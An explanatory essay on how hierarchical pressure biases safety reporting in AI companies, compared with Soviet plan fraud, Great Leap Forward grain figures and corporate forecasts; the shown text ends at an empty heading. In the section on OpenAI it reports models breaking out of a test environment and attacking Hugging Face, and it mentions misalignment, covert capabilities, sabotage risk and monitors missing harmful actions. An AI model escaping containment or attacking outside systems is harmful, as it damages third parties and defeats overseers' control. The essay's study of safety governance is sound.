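# Hierarchical pressure and optimistic safety reporting inside AI organizations

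## How a judgment of risk is made and passed upward in an AI company

People whose superiors have targets to meet tend to report what suits those targets. Soviet factory managers did this with output figures, and managers in market economies have done it with sales forecasts and budgets. Safety estimates are open to the same pressure, because whoever judges a hazard usually works for someone who is also responsible for a schedule, and a high estimate of the risk can make that person miss it.

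The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini), test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or an attack on a well-defended computer network. Their own staff interpret the results, and their own executives decide what to do. A judgment of risk passes from the testers to the executives through a sequence of people called a reporting chain. The executives receive a summary of a summary, sometimes only a few sentences with a word like "unlikely" in them.

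### From a test result to a written claim

A judgment of risk is based on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or significant. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds that OpenAI uses. Automated tests run on every model the framework covers, and staff set in advance the score that suggests danger. Slower "deep dives", which use human experts or laboratory studies, check whether the automated scores reflect what the model can do.

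To judge what a score means for risk, someone compares it with a threshold in the company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation.

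No one can determine a model's risk from measurements alone. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and that judgment brings a person's opinion into the record.

At Anthropic the judgment ends up in a Risk Report, a published assessment of the catastrophic risks of the company's models. The company publishes one every three to six months. It sets out the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the test evidence, the safeguards, the risk that remains after them, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), makes numbered claims in ordinary words, including that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is "low". It also includes a section on limitations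 and a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment.

### Anthropic's chain

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues are then asked to comment on weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company will usually ask trusted outsiders to comment as well. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making these decisions. The Trust is separate from management and can request outside review of the reports.

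One detail matters more than it looks. The internal comments travel with the report all the way to the board and the Trust, so a colleague's objection can get there without the drafters' paraphrase. At least 200 employees also see the full text. (Until July all staff with regular clearance did. Most now get a version with minimal redactions, a change that Anthropic puts down to sensitive material and the company's growth.)

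The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. The extra check is sensible because every competitor can make the same argument at once, but it also makes a pessimistic finding harder to pass upward. Drafters need two approvals if they conclude that the absolute risk is low. They also need approval from the board and the Trust if they conclude that the risk is high but that the company should proceed because of its competitors. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has written a report differently because of this.

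Anthropic's policy doesn't make anyone responsible for the release date, but one of the two approvers is the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's whole business. The other is the Responsible Scaling Officer, and nothing in the policy places that officer outside the chief executive's authority. The two also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Trust.

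Risk Reports and releases also follow separate schedules. A new public model significantly more capable than its predecessors requires its own published analysis, but the full report may come months later. For many releases, then, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the working judgment between reports, based on a shorter document.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, and the group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee, referred to as "OpenAI Leadership", makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

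The advisory group has little power of its own. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Members are supposed to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about the release date. The person who makes the go/no-go decision also accepts whatever risk remains and funds the safeguards. So under the written policies, a release needs two approvers at Anthropic and only one at OpenAI. How much the second approver adds depends on whether the Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse the chief executive without serious personal consequences, which cannot be determined from any policy text.

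OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws. Under the framework, one corporate entity is responsible for compliance in California, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for the purposes of European Union rules. The framework refers readers to the 2025 document for the details of deployment decisions.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides accept that senior people in separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity are now responsible for that work, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, the first person to see the risks across all areas is one level higher than before and sees them through several subordinates'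 summaries.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Under the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, a model that reached an early-warning threshold needed a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council had to review and approve. Google named councils in the framework but no individuals, so an outsider cannot tell who could overrule a council or who was responsible for the launch date.

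OpenAI's reporting chain has produced at least one unwelcome judgment that the company made public. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. The tests were a few days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and it wrote of "great cost and delays". By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have Critical capability, and *Path to Astra* designated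 it the company's first Critical model.

Bad news did reach the executives in this case, but the case is unusual. Weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, so the executives had just seen a demonstration of the danger. There is also a selection problem, because a judgment that someone had softened on the way up would have produced no announcement. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, which could mean that it had quickly specified the missing standard or that its response was milder than the one it had promised.

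Since then, OpenAI has begun to move the judgment earlier. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. At that stage, staff have no launch date to protect, though they still have a training schedule to meet.

### Three sources of optimistic bias

Optimistic bias is a systematic tendency to state risk as lower than the evidence available to the organization warrants. A single bad guess does not count, nor does missing a danger that nobody in the company could have known about, because even an unbiased reporting chain will sometimes underestimate risk.

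Some of the bias can be honest error, where testers believe what they write but underestimate the risk. Mistakes in capability testing tend to understate what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may simply have had a poor prompt, so they don't roughly cancel out as random mistakes would. Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged the resulting risk low. OpenAI addresses the same problem by treating any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

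Uneven scrutiny also produces honest error. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time. A team that reruns every alarming result, and accepts the second result when it is reassuring, will detect the ability only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8, if the two runs are independent). Everyone involved may feel they were careful. Better testing, a second team, and comparison with later events help against this kind of error. Protection for dissenters does little, because nobody disagrees with the conclusion.

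A risk report can also fail because someone does not mention a problem they know about, even if every sentence in the report is true. An employee who has seen a monitor miss a harmful action may assume that a colleague has reported it, or may expect trouble for raising it in the week of a launch. Better tests would not help, because someone already has the finding. The company has to ask employees for such findings, record them, and make it safe to report them.

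Another problem is shading, which means reporting an estimate that differs from one's own belief in the direction a superior prefers. For example, a tester who thinks the risk is one in ten might report one in fifty. Adding another complaint channel is unlikely to change that, because the tester could already report the risk and chose to report the lower number. The remedy has to change the tester's incentives, either by having them report to someone with no stake in the launch or by grading their estimates against what happens.

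A chief executive who reads that a risk is "unlikely" cannot tell whether the author tested badly, left something out or lowered the estimate. Misjudging the cause also does harm. If executives suspect teams of lowering their estimates and mentally double every one, they will overstate the risk whenever a team reports honestly, and that team will learn that executives don't trust its estimates.

### Where the optimism sits in a report

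The most obvious way to understate risk is to understate a dangerous capability, but overstating a safeguard can do as much harm, even when the error looks smaller. For example, if an automatic filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and a report lists the figure as 99%, the share that gets through is 10% instead of 1%, so the report understates the remaining risk tenfold.

In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence, each of which is supposed to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger claim is legitimate to the extent that they are independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds of misalignment start out even and each line of evidence alone would cut them by a factor of four. Four independent lines bring the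 odds down to 1 to 256, but if all four rest on the same observation, the odds fall only to 1 to 4. Each line of evidence could be worded identically in both cases, so the wording alone doesn't show how much uncertainty remains.

A company also chooses how to classify a model when the evidence is inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on that determination alone. OpenAI has at times taken the opposite default, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Equally honest testers with the same evidence can therefore report different conclusions to the person who decides, depending on the company's default.

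Finally, the company can choose a threshold that the model will not cross. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, it decided that steady or slowing overall AI progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Its published reasoning is not unreasonable, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may well stay steady. Still, Anthropic expects to approach the threshold, and it settled an open question in the way that keeps its models below it. Checking the testers would not catch a mistake of this kind, because all their reports could be accurate.

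### Why a clean record proves so little

A few quarters of results show whether a sales forecast was too optimistic, but catastrophes are too rare to test a risk estimate this way. Suppose a company puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand per release when the evidence supports one in a hundred. The chance of getting through twenty releases without a disaster is 98% at the company's figure and 82% at the higher one, so twenty safe releases favor the company's figure by a factor of only about 1.2. It would take about 330 releases without a disaster, all carrying the same risk, to favor one figure over the other by twenty to one, and the models change far too quickly for that. Until a disaster happens, the record slightly favors the lower figure, even if the true risk is ten times higher.

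Precautions also make it harder to tell from the record whether a warning was accurate. If a tester's warning leads to a pause, and the pause prevents a break-in, the files will show a high estimate of risk, an expensive delay and no break-in. They would show the same thing if the tester had overestimated the risk.

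## False reporting under production targets in planned economies

Soviet managers filed false reports of output, even though these should be much easier to catch than an understated risk. Anyone can count tons of steel or walk through an unfinished apartment block. Some managers were caught, and investigators recorded how the deception worked and who had to take part in it.

### Hiding capacity first, inventing output later

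The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, set broad priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. A factory's quota was usually a value in rubles at fixed prices, while a farm's was a weight of grain or meat. Directors then reported output upward as a percentage of their quota.

A director's pay depended heavily on whether plan fulfillment reached 100%. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) notes that a director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases as much as 200%. Repeated failure could also lead to a reprimand or a transfer.

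The people who judged these reports had few other sources. No minister could absorb the detail from every factory, so subordinates chose what to pass upward and how to summarize it. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, traces this problem through the whole Soviet hierarchy. Secrecy made cross-checking even harder. In the 1930s, arms factories often refused to tell the defence ministry, their customer, what its weapons cost to make. They said the costs were a military secret, which Harrison (2002), in *Information and Command*, calls a crude excuse for keeping their bargaining advantage.

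Factory directors wanted low targets, so they had reason to understate what their factories could produce before planners set them. This margin is called slack, and managers in market economies build it into their budgets too. Soviet slack often took the form of hidden reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment the planners didn't know about, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by planting undeclared land. Such reserves protected directors when supplies never arrived or planners raised quotas without warning.

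Directors had another reason to hide capacity, known as the ratchet effect: planners tended to raise the next target after a good result. Consider a hypothetical factory that has a quota of 100 tons but can make 120. If the director delivers all 120, the factory earns a large bonus but perhaps gets a quota of 115 the next year, when a single broken machine could cost everyone the bonus. If the director delivers 101, the factory earns less now but keeps a quota it can easily meet. Soviet planners eventually tried a bonus formula meant to encourage honest forecasts.

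If the reserves ran out and the factory still fell short, the director's incentive switched to overstating output to save the bonus. This was plan fraud, and Russians called the fictitious amounts *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Even then, directors rarely claimed more than they needed. In the 16 cases where Harrison could find the reported figure, the lowest claim was 100% of plan and the median was 100.9%, despite generous rewards for exceeding the plan. He takes this as support for the ratchet effect. The pattern would also make sense if directors preferred the smallest lie that would do because it was easier to hide.

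A planner could not correct for dishonesty with a single adjustment, because the same director who understated capacity in the autumn might overstate output in the spring.

### The archive of plan fraud

Until the Soviet archives opened, most of what Western scholars knew about plan fraud came from émigrés and censored newspapers. Harrison used two sets of secret records. One came from a crackdown that began with a government decree in July 1946 and led to 160 trials by the following June. Officials sent summaries of 59 of these trials to Moscow. The other came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party. The commission examined 101 complaints of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962 and considered 88 of them proven.

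| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average fraud, as share of plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Average public loss, rubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |
| Average private gain, rubles | 80,000 (20 cases) | 171,000 (11 cases) |

For comparison, the average public-sector wage was about 570 rubles a month in 1946. A few very large cases raise the averages, and the median loss was only 20,000 rubles in the trials and 329,000 in the party investigations. Even so, these sums are far too large to be explained by rounding up.

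### Why buyers and superiors had to join in

Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that reports 100 tons but ships 70, leaving its customer 30 tons short and with reason to complain. Plan fraud was therefore often a conspiracy, because the manager needed the victim's cooperation. Buyers usually agreed because they needed the supplier's goodwill, and because a supplier they had exposed could treat them worse the next time.

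Superiors also had reasons to tolerate false reports. On August 31, 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported its August plan complete, although it did not finish until September 15. By the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to do. The provincial party secretary knew and told the director to catch up quietly by October 5. The factory reported 100.3% on October 2 but did not actually reach that figure until October 15. Between those dates, the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. Workers who knew the prize was undeserved began to grumble, and their complaints probably exposed the scheme.

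The party secretary was responsible for plan fulfilment in the province, so exposing the factory would have meant reporting his own failure. Harrison found the same motive among local officials in the countryside, where the largest schemes took place. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, a district of Ukraine, met the managers of collective farms that were short of potatoes. The state procurement office gave the farms receipts for 2,000 tons, to be delivered in spring, and paid them 680,000 rubles. In spring there were no potatoes, and the farms bought back the missing crop at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. On paper the farms had met their plan, and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

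Sometimes officials deceived simply by signing off on unfinished work. At the end of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, plumbing or heating, and some had no roof. Residents exposed the deception, but the provincial party defended the officials responsible. Of Harrison's cases, this one looks most like a safety approval, because officials certified that work met a standard when it did not.

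Superiors rarely stood trial. Officials from local party bodies, local government and the ministries made up about 20% of the people accused in the party's internal investigations but under 6% of defendants at trial.

### Harsh laws, mild consequences

In the 1946–47 crackdown, most offenders went to prison for up to ten years, and courts sentenced four people to death. Judges treated collusion as an offense in itself. Harrison estimates that, after accounting for region and the size of the fraud, each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and roughly a year to the longest. These figures are rough because they come from fewer than 60 trials.

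In ordinary years, penalties for false reporting were light. Four out of five proven party cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and officials considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the amount of the fraud, the number of people involved or the method they used.

Part of the explanation is that experienced managers were scarce. Harrison also thinks leaders tolerated false reports because they would otherwise have had to admit that the plan had been impossible. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, had promised to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. The party chief of Riazan province made huge pledges, Khrushchev praised them in public, and other provinces followed. Farms slaughtered their breeding stock and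 counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. The scheme collapsed in a public scandal in January 1961. Harrison argues that actually meeting the pledges would have been worse, because farms would have had to slaughter even more animals. Subordinates can see that a superior who has publicly endorsed an impossible target has a reason to prefer a false report.

### The frauds nobody caught

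All of Harrison's cases are frauds that were detected. The party files contain fewer than a hundred proven cases over twenty years, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, so they can't be used to estimate how common plan fraud was. Exaggerations of 22% or 25% of the plan were also not typical. Émigrés described small false claims as routine and large ones as dangerous, but small claims hardly appear in the files.

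Harrison tries to estimate how much fraud is missing from the files by borrowing a ratio from surveys of scientists, in which 2% admitted fabricating data and 34% admitted lesser misconduct. If Soviet offenses divided in a similar way, and a third of the major ones reached the files, then only about one minor fraud in a thousand did. The calculation is sound, but there is no reason to expect factory directors to resemble scientists, so it suggests only that the undetected share could be huge.

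The files also contain the least evidence about the safest method, hiding reserves. Only five of the 88 cases involved it, and in all five an insider had complained about something else, such as corruption or nepotism. A manager who kept some spare capacity and committed no other offense had little to fear.

Harrison also infers that rings of three to five people were the best at escaping detection, because the records contain fewer of them than a standard statistical curve (the log-normal) would predict. This inference is weaker, because nobody knows the true distribution of ring sizes, and it need not have followed that curve. Location affected the records too. The fifth of the population living nearest Moscow accounted for half of the party investigations but fewer than a tenth of the trials, perhaps because managers near the capital had better protection from the courts.

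The changes over time are harder to explain by selection. Each additional party case in a year was associated with an increase of more than 10% in the average loss, whereas stricter policing should have turned up smaller offenses in the years with more cases. Harrison concludes that fraud itself rose and fell, and that managers copied one another. The last and highest peak came in 1960, the year before the Riazan scandal broke.

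### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialize China and merge its farms into communes. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed between 16 and 30 million people. In the preliminary draft *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue that false harvest reports kept the central government from responding for two years.

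The size of the exaggeration is fairly certain. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later corrected figures, and every province had overstated its harvest. Jilin's report was the most accurate, at 13% too high. Shandong reported 50 million tons but had grown about 12 million, an overstatement of 308%. Officials openly competed to report the highest yields. In June a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield equal to about 15 tons per hectare, and by late September Qinghai held the record with a claim of 64 tons per hectare.

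China's leaders knew that the figures were inflated and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture estimated the harvest at 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million. In economic theory, a superior who understands a subordinate's incentives can subtract the distortion and make decisions that are right on average, but China's leaders subtracted far too little. They worried about what to do with the expected surplus, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. China exported about 4.2 million tons of grain in 1959, while its harvest fell by 15%.

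Accurate figures may have existed at lower levels of government. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

To show that provinces knew more than the center did, Fan and colleagues compare how each level of government distributed grain. Beijing decided how much a province had to send elsewhere, and after 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected went back to hungry villages. In their draft paper, they use provincial data for 1954 to 1966 to relate both quantities to how far each province's harvest fell below normal each year. In 1956, a flood year, a province sent out about 29 tons less for every 100 tons of shortfall. Beijing gave no such relief in 1959 and 1960, and in 1961 the reduction was only about 12 tons per 100.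 Provincial officials, by contrast, were already returning an extra 15 tons per 100 to the villages in 1959.

That is a clever way to infer what people knew from what they did, but it assumes that Beijing would have sent help if it had understood. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that Mao's power rested on the peasants and that he reversed course in 1961. But by their own account, a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959, and the center told local officials to solve the problem themselves. The leadership was misinformed, but that same year it purged the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for writing to Mao about the false reporting. One of the statistical results is also fragile. The provinces' response in 1959 is no longer statistically significant when the draft measures famine by official death rates and controls for local party membership.

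### Could it have happened without the lies?

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, offer a different explanation. They calculate that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, and find that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates. In their model, both facts result from a procurement system that could not easily gather and act on new information when harvests fell across the country.

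An example with invented numbers shows how inflexibility alone could produce this pattern, without any false reporting. One region expects to harvest 400 kilograms per person and another 300. The government plans to leave everyone 200, so it fixes procurement at 200 in the first region and 100 in the second. Harvests then fall by 20% in both. The first region grows 320, hands over 200 and keeps 120. The second grows 240, hands over 100 and keeps 140, so the more productive region is left with less food.

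Fan and colleagues reply that the system was not that rigid. When floods struck in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's procurement from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent it grain from elsewhere. In their data, procurement followed the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. This is good evidence but not decisive, because a flood is visible and regional, and the government can take more grain from other provinces to help the flooded ones. Meng and colleagues model a shortfall almost everywhere, which is a harder problem.

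The two explanations also overlap. From 1958 officials based procurement on the expected harvest instead of a fixed normal yield, so an inflated forecast led directly to a larger demand for grain. False reports probably made a rigid system much deadlier, but these studies cannot show how many of the deaths were caused by the reports rather than the rigidity.

Evidence on the officials' career motives is weaker than it once looked. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. Excess procurement was about 3% higher under the alternates. However, this measures grain taken, not false reporting, and the American Political Science Review, which published the article, has since warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable and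 that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) found a gap three times as large between officials ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership. It would be unwise to rely heavily on either estimate.

The evidence that the targets themselves did harm is firmer. From 1958 the central government assigned most counties a grain-yield target based on their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistically high. *Radical Target Setting and China’s Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) uses changes in targets at geographic boundaries to estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960, through excessive procurement.

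### Growth figures that land on the target

China's local governments still set annual targets, now for economic growth, and statisticians can look for signs of manipulation without proving that any single report is false. If officials report honestly, nearly as many regions should just miss their target as just meet it. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) examined reported growth from 2002 to 2015. Among prefectures, the level of government below the province, 171 results were at or just above the target and 36 were just below. Among provinces, 39 were at or just above and 11 were just below.

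This method avoids the worst of Harrison's selection problem because it uses all the reports, not only those that investigators exposed. But it can't identify which of the 171 were false, and some may have been true, because officials who see that they will fall short can borrow and build until they reach the target. Lyu and colleagues tried to separate false growth from real growth by predicting growth from electricity use, freight and bank lending, and treating the unexplained remainder as growth that existed only on paper. They found strong bunching in the remainder and some in the predicted part. The remainder is an imperfect measure of false reporting, since it also includes any real growth that uses little power or freight.

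*Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) finds that Chinese regions that were behind on their targets increased infrastructure spending, land sales and debt. From 2011 to 2019, overoptimistic targets added local government debt worth 14% of GDP. Over the same years, the link between local growth and firms' revenue, retail sales and productivity fell to nearly zero, according to *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a summary of the study by Stanford's SCCEI. A number can therefore stop being informative even if nobody falsifies it. The study also finds a ratchet effect, in which targets rise quickly in booms and come down slowly afterward.

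### What carries over to AI companies

None of this evidence comes from an AI company, and some of the conditions are very different, but the superior's position is similar. The party secretary in Cheliabinsk gained from the tank factory's false report because he had the same target to meet. A chief executive who approves releases, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, gains from a reassuring estimate of risk in much the same way. Such an executive could benefit just by accepting convenient estimates without many questions, and would not have to ask anyone to understate the risk.

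The sharp cutoff in Soviet bonuses, where a director at 99% of plan lost the whole bonus, also has a counterpart in AI organizations. A model just over a capability threshold can require expensive safeguards or a delay that a model just under it does not. Some evidence suggests that rewards of this kind matter outside dictatorships. In a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that Harrison cites, 6.6% of firms whose senior executives had no performance pay reported accounting fraud, compared with 10.5% where performance pay made up to half of total pay and 15.5% where it made up more. Firms with different pay structures also differ in other ways, so the survey can't show that performance pay caused the fraud.

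AI safety reports do not measure physical output, which probably makes the problem worse for AI companies. The missing steel left a customer 30 tons short, so the manager needed accomplices, any of whom might talk. A tester who slightly understates a risk leaves no customer short, so the tester needs no accomplice and may not need to tell a provable lie. Criminal law also offers less help, because an inspector could check the quantities in a Soviet plan report, whereas a prosecutor would struggle to prove that "unlikely" was dishonest. Soviet experience suggests that even severe penalties achieve little if officials almost never apply them.

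AI companies face outside checks that the Chinese government did not face in 1959. The government had closed the private grain markets, so no rising price could reveal a shortage, and it controlled the press. Once an AI company releases a model, its customers, its rivals and independent researchers can all test it and publish what they find. An employee who objects can also look for work at a competitor, whereas a Soviet manager expelled from the party had no comparable alternative. But rivals also add to the pressure to launch, and outsiders can't test a model that a company is using only internally.

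Slack might appear in AI companies too. If a team finishes its safety tests in two weeks when the schedule allowed four, managers may allow only two the next time, which gives the team a reason not to finish early. It is unknown whether this happens. Outsiders might find the bunching test easier to apply, by checking whether models' scores on dangerous capabilities cluster just below the level that would trigger stricter safeguards. However, Lyu and colleagues had 14 years of reports from many local governments, and the few frontier companies have published far fewer comparable scores.

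## Biased forecasts and budgets inside companies

Soviet directors understated their factories' capacity when planners set quotas and overstated output when the period ended. A manager in a market economy can have reasons to both understate and overstate the same forecast, because companies often use it for several purposes.

Suppose the head of a division privately expects to sell 100 units next year. The company needs that figure to decide how many units to make. But if the division is competing with others for investment, its head does better to forecast 120, since headquarters will put money where sales look strongest. If the head's bonus depends on beating the forecast, it is better to forecast 90. When a company uses the same forecast for planning, allocating resources and judging performance, headquarters cannot tell from the number alone what the division head believes.

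Knöll (2018), in *The Goal of Forecasting*, studied biased forecasts inside a multinational based in Germany with about 110,000 employees. Its subsidiaries agreed profit targets with headquarters, and their operating managers had reasons to reach them, often including bonuses. A different manager in each subsidiary forecast its cash flows, and the finance department used these forecasts to decide how much protection to buy against currency movements. Operating managers could improve a weak year's results by paying some invoices after the year ended, and they did not necessarily tell the forecaster. Using 102,360 forecasts from the 99 largest subsidiaries, Knöll concluded that the profit targets distorted the forecasts headquarters relied on.

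Knöll didn't know the actual targets, though, and estimated each one from the subsidiary's results over the previous three years. So a forecaster who moves a prediction toward that figure may be helping colleagues hit a target, or may just expect a normal year.

### Budgets that are easy to meet

Many companies let lower-level managers help set their own budgets because those managers know the work best. This also lets them build in slack by understating revenue or overstating costs. If headquarters bases its public forecast on these budgets, investors rely on a forecast that includes the slack. Japan is a good place to look for this effect because its stock exchange requires listed firms to report earnings forecasts, and Yasukata (2016) notes in *Management Forecasts Ratcheting and its Effect on Management Forecast Errors* that surveys have found these forecasts to be closely linked with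 internal budgets.

For *Budgetary Participation and Management Earnings Forecasts*, Ishida and Iwasawa (2022) surveyed Japanese listed firms by mail and compared the answers with the firms' forecasts and results. The survey measured participation in budgeting on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point raised the chance of a pessimistic public forecast by 2.7 to 3.2 percentage points, according to the American Accounting Association's summary, *Budgetary Participation and Top Managers’ Earnings Forecasts*. Moving from 1 to 7 would therefore add 16 to 19 percentage points, if the effect is the same at every step.

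The association was stronger where lower-level managers' pay depended closely on performance, as one would expect if slack was the cause. A survey can't fully rule out that cautious companies both consult their managers more and forecast lower for unrelated reasons. If slack is the right explanation, the executives who publish the forecast may be passing on estimates that their subordinates had already lowered, without intending to mislead anyone.

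### Higher forecasts when money is at stake

Start-ups seeking investment have the opposite incentive. Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand compared the forecasts of American companies backed by venture capital with their later results. IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, a summary of the study, reports that the forecasts overstated profits by an average of 35% one year ahead, 67% three years ahead and 122% five years ahead.

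One year ahead, the companies understated their revenue but understated their expenses by even more, so their profit forecasts were too high. The low revenue forecasts might suggest that they were wary of a number investors would soon check, but a founder who feared missing the target would have overstated expenses. Understating them looks more like the choice of a founder who wants to seem frugal, or the mistake of one who has sincerely underestimated how much the work will cost.

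The bias was much larger where outsiders would have had trouble checking the forecasts. Biotechnology firms, whose value lies mostly in patents and research, had a profit bias eight times as large as retailers'. Their five-year revenue forecasts were 305% too high, compared with 3% for retailers. IESE Insight suggests that managers exaggerate more when investors can't detect it. That is plausible, but biotechnology revenue is also harder to predict, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

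Keum and Eggers (2018), in *Setting the Bar*, tested the reasons for forecasting high and low in the same data, which covered 5,952 firm-years at public companies between 2002 and 2012. They subtracted each firm's actual annual earnings per share from its earliest forecast, so a positive result meant the target had been too ambitious. They expected firms with heavy debts to forecast high to attract money, and firms owned by many small institutional investors to forecast low, because such investors tend to sell quickly after bad news. Institutions holding more than 5% of a firm are usually more patient, so they should make managers less afraid of missing a target.

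The results matched all three expectations. An increase of one standard deviation in debt raised the chance of missing the forecast by 3.9 percentage points. The same increase in small institutional holdings lowered the chance by 3.1 points, and the same increase in large holdings raised it by 3.1 points. Most of the effect of debt came from debt due within a year. To check whether firms had borrowed because the year was already going badly, Keum and Eggers looked at long-term loans that firms had taken out long before and that happened to fall due that year. They found about the same effect.

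These effects are modest. Adding debt and ownership to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 6.9% to 8.1%. The evidence for deliberately low targets is also less robust than the evidence for high ones. When Keum and Eggers measured each target against the results of other firms in the industry, small institutional holdings were associated with higher targets instead of lower ones.

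Firms seem more likely to bias their forecasts, whether upward or downward, when the bias is hard to detect. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that when investors would have had difficulty detecting bias, firms in financial trouble issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy firms. Under the same conditions, firms in industries with few competitors issued more pessimistic forecasts than others, possibly to deter new rivals.

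### Executives who believe their own forecasts

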